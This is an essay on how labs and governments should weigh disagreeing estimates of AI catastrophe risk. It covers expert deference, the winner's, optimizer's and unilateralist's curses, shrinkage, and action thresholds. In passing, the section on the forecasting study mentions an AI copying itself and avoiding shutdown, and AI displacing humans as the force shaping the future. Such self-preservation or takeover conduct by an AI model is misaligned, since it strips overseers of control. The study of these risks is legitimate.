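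He also thought that modest people ignore evidence about themselves. Every crank trusts his own methods, but someone who has practised making calibrated forecasts and checked the results has more evidence about herself than that trust. He argued that if you could judge yourself only as a member of a broad group, such as people who trust their own methods, you should now think there is about a one-in-three chance that you are asleep, because people spend about a third of their lives asleep and rarely notice when they are dreaming. He pointed out that modest atheists don't average their views with those of the world's believers, so they are already using their own judgment about when to defer.

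Lewis tries to apply his rule to God. He gives theism a probability of about 10%, because most believers didn't reach their belief independently and well-informed people lean towards atheism, but some very able people believe. When critics say that a field's institutions are broken, he asks how the critics are any better. Political bias may distort economics, but amateurs have political biases too, and they know less economics. Most philosophers reject such strong deference, so following his rule seems to require abandoning it. He exempts the rule from itself and admits that this is inelegant.

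Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Lewis would give extra weight to someone with a proven record, and Yudkowsky became reluctant to overrule his colleague Anna Salamon after she proved right about a teaching project he had spent months on. They differ most over what to do when nobody has a relevant record, as with AI catastrophe. I think Lewis has the better default in that case, because most people who believe they are exceptions are wrong. But his rule requires a consensus of the right experts, and it is unclear who they are for AI risk.

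### Choosing the experts

In a 2018 debate, Lewis and Oliver Habryka discussed how the expert consensus can depend on which experts you ask. Theologians mostly believe in God, philosophers mostly don't, and philosophers of religion mostly do, perhaps because believers are more likely to choose that subject. Lewis conceded that a person can adjust the list of experts until it supports what she already thought. Habryka added that some experts can't give usable answers. He had heard that when the funder Open Philanthropy asked experts how likely various risks were, some said "high" and couldn't say whether they meant 50% or 70%.

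Several groups could count as the experts on AI risk. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have never studied how one might cause a catastrophe. AI safety researchers have studied this, but they are a self-selected group. Superforecasters earned their record mostly on other questions. Specialists and superforecasters disagreed so much in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that a government's estimate of the risk would depend heavily on which group it deferred to.

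Lewis discusses a similar choice from the early 1940s. Someone who asked explosives experts whether a bomb could soon be thousands of times more powerful would have heard "no", while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said "yes". The physicists were the right people to ask, but you had to understand that the question was about atomic nuclei to know that. The philosopher Alvin Goldman lists other clues that outsiders can use, including how well experts answer their critics, who else agrees with them, their credentials, their interests and their past record. On AI, it is hard for an outsider to judge how well experts answer their critics, and agreement is weak evidence if everyone has read the same authors. A government should at least choose its experts before it knows their answers, and publish what its estimate would have been with a different group.

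### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and concerned specialists put it at 20%. The study took place in April and May 2023 and tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people for each side, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had suggested the concerned group. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

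The discussion barely narrowed the gap between the sceptics' median estimate, which started at 0.10%, and the concerned group's, which started at 25%. If each side had given the other equal weight, both would have ended at about 12.5% using the ordinary average, or 1.8% using the geometric mean of the odds. The discussion didn't cause all of the movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

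Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Different expectations for the next few years don't seem to explain it either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that no single question was likely to do much better, because people who expected one answer to settle their dispute would already disagree less. Economic growth and most measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, so even large surprises about either may leave the two sides almost as far apart.

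The two groups differed more about what happens after AI becomes powerful. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years were close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which still matters because a danger in 2060 requires very different policies today from one in 2800.

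These differences reflected the groups' starting points. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Watching peers may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but a group whose members all wait for one another may change its view very late.

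*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The study used a group of language models to break down the guests' arguments, and compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and much less about values or present facts. For instance, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. This is encouraging because evidence can in principle settle such questions, although what people say on a podcast may not be what convinced them.

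### Reasons to move less

A lab has a good reason to move less if it has evidence that the experts haven't seen. But the experts may have evidence of their own, and Lewis warns that people usually overrate their own discoveries. He suggests that the lab's estimate should be its forecast of what the experts would say if they knew what the lab knows. The lab can test that forecast by showing its results to a few of them in confidence. If it expects them to move from 1% to 15% and they move only to 3%, its evidence is weaker than the lab thought.

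Finding a specific error in the consensus is also a good reason to depart from it, but only by as much as the error explains. Suppose the experts think there is a 5% chance that a model can plan an attack without help. They put the risk of serious harm at 15% if it can and about 0.3% if it can't, which gives an overall estimate of about 1%. If the lab's tests show beyond doubt that the model can plan an attack, the corrected consensus is 15%, and the lab still needs another argument for its own estimate of 30%.

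A better record on similar questions justifies more weight as well. Suppose a funder starts by giving each side an even chance of having the better model of AI, and the side that says 30% then assigns four times as much probability as the other to what happens. The funder should give that side 80% of the weight, which raises the ordinary average from 15.5% to 24.2%. But this works only if the forecasts depended on the same beliefs as the disputed estimate, and forecasts of mathematics scores mostly don't. Correct forecasts of whether models would resist shutdown, or whether companies would delay a release after a bad test result, should change the weights more, because the two sides disagree about AI's goals and society's response.

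## Why do those who act tend to be those who overestimated?

When several people could take the same step and only one does, she usually thinks better of it than the others do. She may know more, but even if everyone is equally well informed, the one who acts tends to be the one whose errors made the step look most attractive. So even a lab that has weighed the experts' opinions fairly should consider why it is the one acting. Three engineers first described this problem as it arose in the oil business.

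### The winner's curse

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, noted that the industry had earned less on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico than it would have at a local credit union. Companies bought the rights in sealed-bid auctions, after their experts had estimated how much each tract was worth. Even if the estimates were right on average, some were far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tended to bid the most, so companies tended to win the tracts their experts had overrated and lose the ones they had underrated. This is the winner's curse. It gets worse as the number of bidders grows, so the engineers wrote that a company might feel fine about beating two or three rivals but should worry if it had beaten 50.

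*The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) reviews evidence from oil lease auctions. In a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. One study of 1,223 Gulf leases found that 62% were dry and only 22% made a profit. Other economists, using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, concluded that companies would have made money on the same sales. But they also found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

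The winner's curse can occur even when a group is too pessimistic on average. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (1983), Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to business students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Similarly, most experts could be underestimating a risk from AI while the one organisation that acts on it is overestimating it.

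To avoid the curse, a bidder has to estimate what the prize is worth given that she wins it, which people find hard. In another of the experiments Thaler describes, a company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. The owners know the value and will accept any offer that at least matches it. A buyer who offers $60 succeeds only if the shares are worth $60 or less to the owners. On average, they are then worth $30 to the owners and $45 to her, so she loses $15 a share. Any positive offer loses money on average, but more than 90% of participants made one. When 69 business students played 20 rounds and saw the result of each, only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

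Bidders can also be too cautious. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, show that fear of the curse can keep companies from bidding, so some worthwhile tracts go unsold.

### The optimizer's curse

A person who chooses among several options has the same problem even if she has no rivals. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that if she takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, she should expect to be disappointed. In the paper's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

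That figure follows from the average gap between two such estimates, which is 2/√π, or 1.13. With three estimates, the distance from the lowest to the highest is always half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, so it averages 1.69. Errors in either direction are equally likely, so on average the highest estimate is as far above zero as the lowest is below it. The highest therefore averages half of 1.69, or 0.85.

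The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30, it is about two standard deviations, according to the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options truly differ in value. If each of three options is truly one standard deviation better than the next, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). They had first reported 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.

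A dissenter can make this mistake by looking for her biggest disagreements with the experts. Suppose a lab estimates 30 different risks, compares its answers with the experts', and acts on the one where its estimate is highest relative to theirs. Even if the experts are right about all 30, the lab will find at least one risk that they seem to have badly underestimated. A sceptic can just as easily find one on the same list that they seem to have exaggerated.

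### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. This is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the prior in proportion to how noisy the estimate is. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the formula is:

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

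The prior variance measures how much the true values of such options usually differ, and the error variance measures how noisy the estimates are. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, the weight w is 1/5, so an estimate of 10 shrinks to 2.

The same method works for probabilities if we apply it to the logarithm of the odds. The experts' 1% is the prior, and the lab's 20% is a noisy reading of what a perfect analysis would show. If the prior and the reading are equally uncertain, the result is 4.8%, the same as the geometric mean of the odds. If the reading has four times the variance, the result is 1.9%. If the lab has already moved its estimate towards the experts' for the same reason, it shouldn't shrink it again, because that would count their opinion twice.

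Shrinkage can also change which option looks best. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes, whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half were well studied, and the errors in their estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives. The other half were speculative. They were equally effective on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, and that was usually a mistake. She would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative programmes. Shrinkage multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With that correction, she chose a well-studied programme about 90% of the time.

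A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that funders make this mistake when they compare AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, since the value of the research is much more uncertain. But the true value of AI safety projects probably also varies more. If the spread of true values is larger by the same factor as the spread of errors, w is the same for both causes, and the funder has no reason to shrink one estimate more than the other.

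The formula is only as good as its inputs. Here is what happens to the estimate of 10 under other assumptions:

| Prior mean | Prior variance | Error variance | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 24 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Someone who dislikes the result can easily find a prior that changes it, but the estimate itself provides a partial check on that choice. Under the assumptions in the first row, an estimate of 10 or more would occur only about once in 250,000 tries. Anyone who gets one should suspect that the assumptions are wrong, which would make the adjusted figure of 2 unreliable too. The right figure may be close to 10 if true values are occasionally enormous, or almost zero if the analysis is occasionally wildly wrong.

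Nobody has a record of true values for AI catastrophe from which to calculate either variance. This is one of the obstacles to using the formula that titotal lists. Another is that errors shared between options weaken the curse, so an evaluator who assumes independent errors will shrink her estimates too much. She will also shrink them too much if she has already discounted them for weak evidence. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, already multiplies the benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from a single experiment.

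### The unilateralist's curse

Auction winners who overpay mostly hurt themselves, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can do something that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each estimates the value of the action with an independent, unbiased error. If each acts whenever her own estimate is positive, the group will act too often, because whether it acts depends on the highest estimate rather than the average.

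If an action is truly worth −1 and members' estimates of its value have errors with a standard deviation of 1, a member will act by mistake when her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. The chance that at least one member acts is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%, in a group of four, and 82% in a group of ten. If the action is truly worth +1, the opposite mistake is rare, because someone will nearly always see that it is worth doing.

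A member can correct for this without talking to anyone. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the action is worth if all the others have considered it and declined. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold when true values are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1 and everyone uses the same threshold. A person on her own should act if her estimate is above 0, a member of a group of two if it is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four if it is above 1.

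Shrinkage helps explain these numbers. The prior and error variances are equal, so an estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5. Three colleagues declining to act is evidence that the action is worth less, and is just strong enough to lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0. In a group of four, the higher threshold reduces the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it also leaves a 6% chance that nobody takes an action worth +1.

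### Sharing, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people in this position who are acting for the common good. Each person should become less likely to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. They suggest three ways to do this.

The most natural remedy is for the members to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. But people often still disagree after a full discussion, and they may not know who else could act. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists are deciding whether to reveal how to make a virus more contagious.

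If they can't talk, each can adjust her own estimate, as in the threshold calculation. But the forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes that if everyone treats the others' inaction as evidence against acting, nobody acts, and the inaction is no longer evidence of anything. In the post's model, people who favour the action avoid this problem by taking it only some of the time. Suppose 15 scientists must each decide whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgment, a harmful paper comes out 99% of the time. If each scientist who favours publication has about a 15% chance of publishing, a harmful paper comes out 43% of the time. If they vote, it comes out only 2% of the time.

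The third remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought," as Bostrom and colleagues put it. A member can go on thinking that the others are wrong and still leave the decision to a law, a committee or a vote. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest member act, keeps the group from making more mistakes than one person would. The table compares some of these rules for a group of five, using the same errors as before.

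| Rule | Chance that an action worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an action worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts if her estimate is above 0 | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone acts if her estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| The tallest member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

If a real vote is impossible, a member can imagine one and act only if she thinks a majority would agree. This works less well if she assumes that others think as she does.

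Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those who can take an action leaves out anyone who judged it too dangerous and never developed the means. A vote among leading AI labs would have this flaw, since it would exclude researchers who refused to build the kind of AI those labs develop. It would also exclude the public, who would bear much of the harm.

### An AI release and an AI veto

Four hypothetical labs each have a model that is very good at breaking into computers. Any of them could publish it for anyone to download, and the others couldn't undo that. Publishing is worthwhile only if the chance of serious harm is below 10%, and the true chance is 20%. Those chances are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so a lab will publish by mistake if it understates the odds by a factor of more than 2.25. If each lab has a one-in-six chance of making an error that large, there is about a 50% chance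 that at least one publishes. The lab that publishes will probably be the one that most underestimated the danger. Under the assumptions behind the threshold of 1, each lab should publish only if its own estimate is below about 5%.

Labs may have safer options than publishing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a lab that can give a new AI model to defenders of computer systems before attackers get it. For Anthropic's step from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much more capable Mythos Preview, releasing to defenders first did better than immediate public release in 95% of runs. But defenders lose their head start as soon as another lab publishes something comparable, so this option also depends on the least cautious lab. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competition can make matters worse, because labs that distrust their rivals' safety have a reason to race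 ahead of them.

In this example, the curse applies more to a lab that thinks the danger is unusually low, because it can impose its view on everyone by publishing. A lab that thinks the danger is unusually high can only withhold its own model. If it's wrong, it may lose money, but the other three labs can still publish.

The pattern reverses when one party can block something. Suppose five countries negotiate a treaty that would let them inspect one another's largest AI data centres, and it takes effect only if all five ratify it. If the treaty is truly worth +1 and the errors are the same as before, each government has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one refuses is 58%. The arithmetic is the same as for a harmful action, with the signs reversed. The government that refuses is probably the one that most underrated the treaty, whether because it thinks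 AI is harmless or that inspections would create a false sense of security.

A government should therefore consider that the other four were willing to sign, and refuse only if its estimate is well below zero. Letting the treaty take effect once three countries have ratified it would also reduce the problem. But that may not be realistic for this treaty, because an agreement that leaves out a country with many of the world's data centres may be worth very little.

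### Whether people correct for the curse

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people allow for any of this. (Joshua Lewis, the lead author, is not the Lewis who argues for deference to experts.) They ran eight experiments with 1,518 people. Participants shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could make a risky event happen. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, while members of the public played games for money.

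People in the experiments had two opposing habits. They often acted when their own information made an action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes declined to act when acting looked worthwhile. The first habit was usually stronger, so people acted too often overall. The second restrained them more when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

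Only a few labs can build the most powerful models, and they know the stakes are high, so this is somewhat reassuring. However, a lab that expects a rival to release a similar model within weeks may not feel solely responsible for what follows. The professionals were also answering hypothetical questions, without investors or competitors to worry about. Fear of blame won't necessarily make people cautious by the right amount, since it depends on who would be blamed as well as on what the others might know.

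### Lone dissenters and shared errors

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done a great deal of good, citing examples from Harriet Tubman to Stanislav Petrov. It argues that lone actors already face plenty of obstacles, including loyalty to friends, lost funding and prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to them.

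Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them. One reply is that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to see the papers. Bostrom and colleagues also suspect that people remember the lone actors who succeeded better than those who failed. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm, that may be because people used to be far too deferential, and the curse happened to push them closer to the right balance. The curse would still do harm where people have become less deferential, as Bostrom and colleagues think they have in science, which now rewards originality.

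The principle depends on what other safeguards exist. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that existing institutions often manage the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch dangers. Most entrepreneurs are too optimistic, but society gains from letting them try. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, which somewhat weakens his argument about it, but a lab still can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

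In the model, people's errors are also independent, which is unlikely if they read the same research and use the same tests. Shared errors weaken the curse. If the four members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that someone takes an action worth −1 falls from 50% to about 37%. If their errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for one person. A lab whose members share errors would therefore be too cautious if it used the thresholds for independent errors.

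But shared errors also make voting less useful. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote reduces bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", because a vote is more useful when the voters have thought for themselves. If the four labs in the example all relied on the same safety test, a unanimous vote to publish would be little better than one lab's decision.

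## How likely must a risk be before acting on it is justified?

After a lab or government estimates a risk, it still has to decide whether the probability is high enough to justify a particular action. That depends on the action's downsides and how much harm it would prevent. For many actions, the decision is the same at 1% as at 20%.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the share of that loss that an action would prevent, and C the cost of the action. On average the action saves p × r × L, so it is worth taking if:

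p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the action threshold:

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on defences against an AI-assisted attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. If the defences would prevent 10% of the damage, they would save $100 billion in an attack, so the spending is justified if the chance of an attack is at least 1%. An official who puts that chance at 20% expects the defences to save $20 billion. A colleague who puts it at 1% expects them to save what they cost, so she has no reason to object, and their disagreement about the probability need not affect the decision.

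If the defences would prevent only 1% of the damage, the threshold rises to 10%, and the officials disagree about what to do. Suppose the first official averages the two estimates, 20% and 1%, and gives his own estimate of 20% a weight of w. He should act only if 20w + (1 − w) is more than 10, so w must be above 9/19, or about 47%. If he averages the logarithms of the odds instead, w must be above about 75%.

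A tenfold change in r matters as much as a tenfold change in p, but surveys regularly ask experts for p and seldom for r, the share of the danger that a particular policy would remove. Two officials who both put p at 5% could still disagree about r, because one thinks the defences would stop most attackers and the other thinks attackers would find a way around them. By the same formula, a lab that wants to drop a precaution because it thinks experts exaggerate the danger should do so only if p is below the threshold.

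The probability matters more for deciding how much to spend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2002 result from information security by Gordon and Loeb. Under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. For the $1 trillion attack, that ceiling is $3.7 billion at a probability of 1% and $74 billion at 20%. The best amount could be far lower than the ceiling in both cases.

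### Extinction and the value of growth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. The paper's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. It also assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if it cares only about people alive today. For comparison, it gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

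The best amount to spend on reducing the risk rises to 23.2% of GDP if the risk is 2% and falls to 8.3% if it is 0.5%. It reaches zero at a risk of roughly 0.3%, or at a risk of 1% if the spending is only a fifth as effective as assumed. Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best amount was zero. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes, so Jones had to assume a figure, and the case for large spending depends on that figure as much as on the risk.

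People's values can also change the threshold a lot. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates the highest risk of immediate extinction that a government should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. The answer depends mostly on γ, the Ramsey rule's measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, the highest acceptable risk is about 45%, so someone who estimates the risk at 1% and someone who estimates it at 20% should both want the AI. If γ is 1.5, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%, and both should reject it. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is closer to most estimates of how individuals behave, but they warn that people's attitudes to consumption may reveal little about how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

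Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a far higher figure by counting years of life for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. Launching it immediately then gives them more expected years than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the limit would be 33%. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent. One problem is that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The calculation also excludes future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves for later work.

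### When the action could do harm

The basic formula assumes that a failed precaution only wastes money. If the action has a probability q of causing a loss H, it is worth taking only if:

p × r × L > C + q × H

Suppose the $1 billion precaution is a delay that would prevent 10% of the damage but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a careless rival take the lead and cause a $1 trillion disaster. That risk adds $1 billion to the expected cost and doubles the threshold for acting from 1% to 2%, so the officials who agreed about the defences would disagree about the delay.

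Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. It could come too early and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. It could drive the work underground, to less cooperative countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. Someone who wants a pause should estimate them as carefully as she estimates the risk from AI, since her opponents may accept her estimate of that risk but still dispute her estimate of how a pause would turn out.

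### Waiting for evidence

Someone who is unsure may be able to wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why waiting can be worth some sacrifice. If a country develops a wilderness and then learns that it was more valuable preserved, it can't get the wilderness back. Preserving it leaves the country free to develop it later, which gives preservation extra value even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

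Suppose a lab is deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. Publishing it would gain society $10 billion if the model is harmless and cost $20 billion if it is dangerous. The lab puts the chance of danger at 20%, so publishing now has an expected value of $4 billion (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). But if three months of tests would establish whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would cost $1 billion, waiting has an expected value of $7 billion (0.8 × 10 − 1), because the lab would publish only a harmless model.

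Compared with publishing immediately, waiting is now better for the lab if the chance of danger is above 5%, but abandoning the model is better only if the chance is above 33%. At its own estimate of 20%, the lab should wait. Experts who say 1% would still prefer to publish now, but a dispute over three months of tests is much smaller than one over cancelling the model. Waiting would be $0.8 billion worse than publishing immediately by the experts' estimate, and $3 billion better by the lab's.

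Real tests can't establish for certain whether a model is dangerous. If they would flag only half of dangerous models, along with 2% of harmless ones, the probability of danger needed to justify waiting rises from 5% to about 12%. If the lab would learn nothing in three months, waiting would cost it $1 billion and bring no benefit.

Bostrom finds that very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour only a short delay before launching an AI. When progress is fast, researchers soon make the AI much safer, and when it is slow, they achieve little by waiting while about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks researchers would learn fastest once they could study a finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years. The pause would be shorter if the system kept passing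 safety tests and longer if it kept failing them. This plan works only if the developer is willing to delay the launch when the system fails a test.

Waiting can also destroy the option to act. If a government waits for better evidence before deciding whether to stop the lab, and the lab publishes in the meantime, no later law can recall the downloads. A temporary ban on publication would let the government decide later whether to allow it. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends this kind of step when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is. He argues that they should accept some loss now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share.

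Regulation can be hard to reverse too. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely remove rules once they have made them, so regulating also gives up an option. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it. A three-month ban that expires automatically is easier to undo than a new licensing agency. A lower probability of danger should therefore be enough to justify the ban, even if both would be equally burdensome in their first three months.

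### Rules for when nobody trusts a probability

All of this assumes that the decision-maker has a probability she is willing to use. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes separately argued that some questions give us no sound basis for assigning a probability. Keynes later observed that people who know their own judgment is worthless fall back on everyone else's, and warned that this habit was liable to collapse when everyone knows very little. If he was right, an expert consensus that a risk is 1% should reassure a government only if the experts have some evidence for it.

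Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks complete uncertainty is rare. More often, a regulator can say that the chance of a catastrophe is, for example, between 1% and 20%, but can't be more precise. If the whole range is above or below the threshold for action, she knows whether to act, but if the threshold falls inside the range, she needs another rule.

Suppose a government can allow the release of a powerful model, hold it back for testing or ban it. Testing would cost $20 billion and prevent 70% of the harm if the model is dangerous. A ban would prevent all the harm but lose $200 billion of benefits. The table shows the losses in billions of dollars.

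| Option | Model is harmless | Model is dangerous | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Hold for testing | 20 | 320 | 320 | 120 |
| Ban | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A government that trusted an estimate of the risk would allow the release if the estimate was below about 3%, hold the model if it was between 3% and 60%, and ban the model if it was above 60%. It would therefore allow the release at 1% but hold the model at 20%.

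Under the maximin rule, a government chooses the option with the least bad worst case, which here is the ban. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considers the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in some conditions. Compared with testing, the ban improves the worst case by $120 billion but costs $180 billion more if the model is harmless. Evidence may not change the choice, because a model that passes an imperfect test could still be dangerous, so the worst cases stay the same. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin in a broad class of problems.

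The worst outcome of a ban may also be worse than the table shows, if a hostile country builds the model first or people die of diseases the model would have cured. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein argued that taking precautions against every risk would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

Sunstein's catastrophic-harm version of the precautionary principle is more limited. Under it, regulators should take special precautions against a catastrophe while considering what they give up. He thinks avoiding the worst case makes most sense when it is much worse than the worst case under the alternative and when avoiding it doesn't sacrifice very large benefits. In the example, this favours testing, which reduces the worst loss by $680 billion for a cost of $20 billion. The principle is less helpful when precautions are expensive, because it doesn't specify how large a sacrifice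 is too large. Sunstein admits that the hardest cases need judgment. If regulators end up taking too many precautions, his response is "so be it", although the excess could harm people such as patients waiting for a new drug.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed another rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An option's regret is its loss minus the loss from the option that would have been best in hindsight. If the government allows a dangerous model, it loses $1,000 billion when it would have lost $200 billion under a ban, so its regret is $800 billion. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is testing. Manski applies this rule to public policy in general in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) and to climate change in his lectures on *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023).

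However, adding an option that the government would never choose can change which of the other options minimax regret recommends. Suppose that, for a premium of $300 billion, foreign insurers offer to pay the government $1,200 billion if it allows the release and the model proves dangerous. With this insurance, allowing the release would cost the government $300 billion if the model is harmless and $100 billion if it is dangerous. The smallest possible loss from a dangerous model is now $100 billion, so the largest regret from testing rises to $220 billion, while the largest regret from a ban stays at $200 billion. The government should therefore switch from testing to a ban because of an offer it won't accept. Montiel Olea and colleagues also found that when data leave enough unknown, infinitely many decision rules are optimal under minimax regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random,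 which a government would struggle to defend when deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous model.

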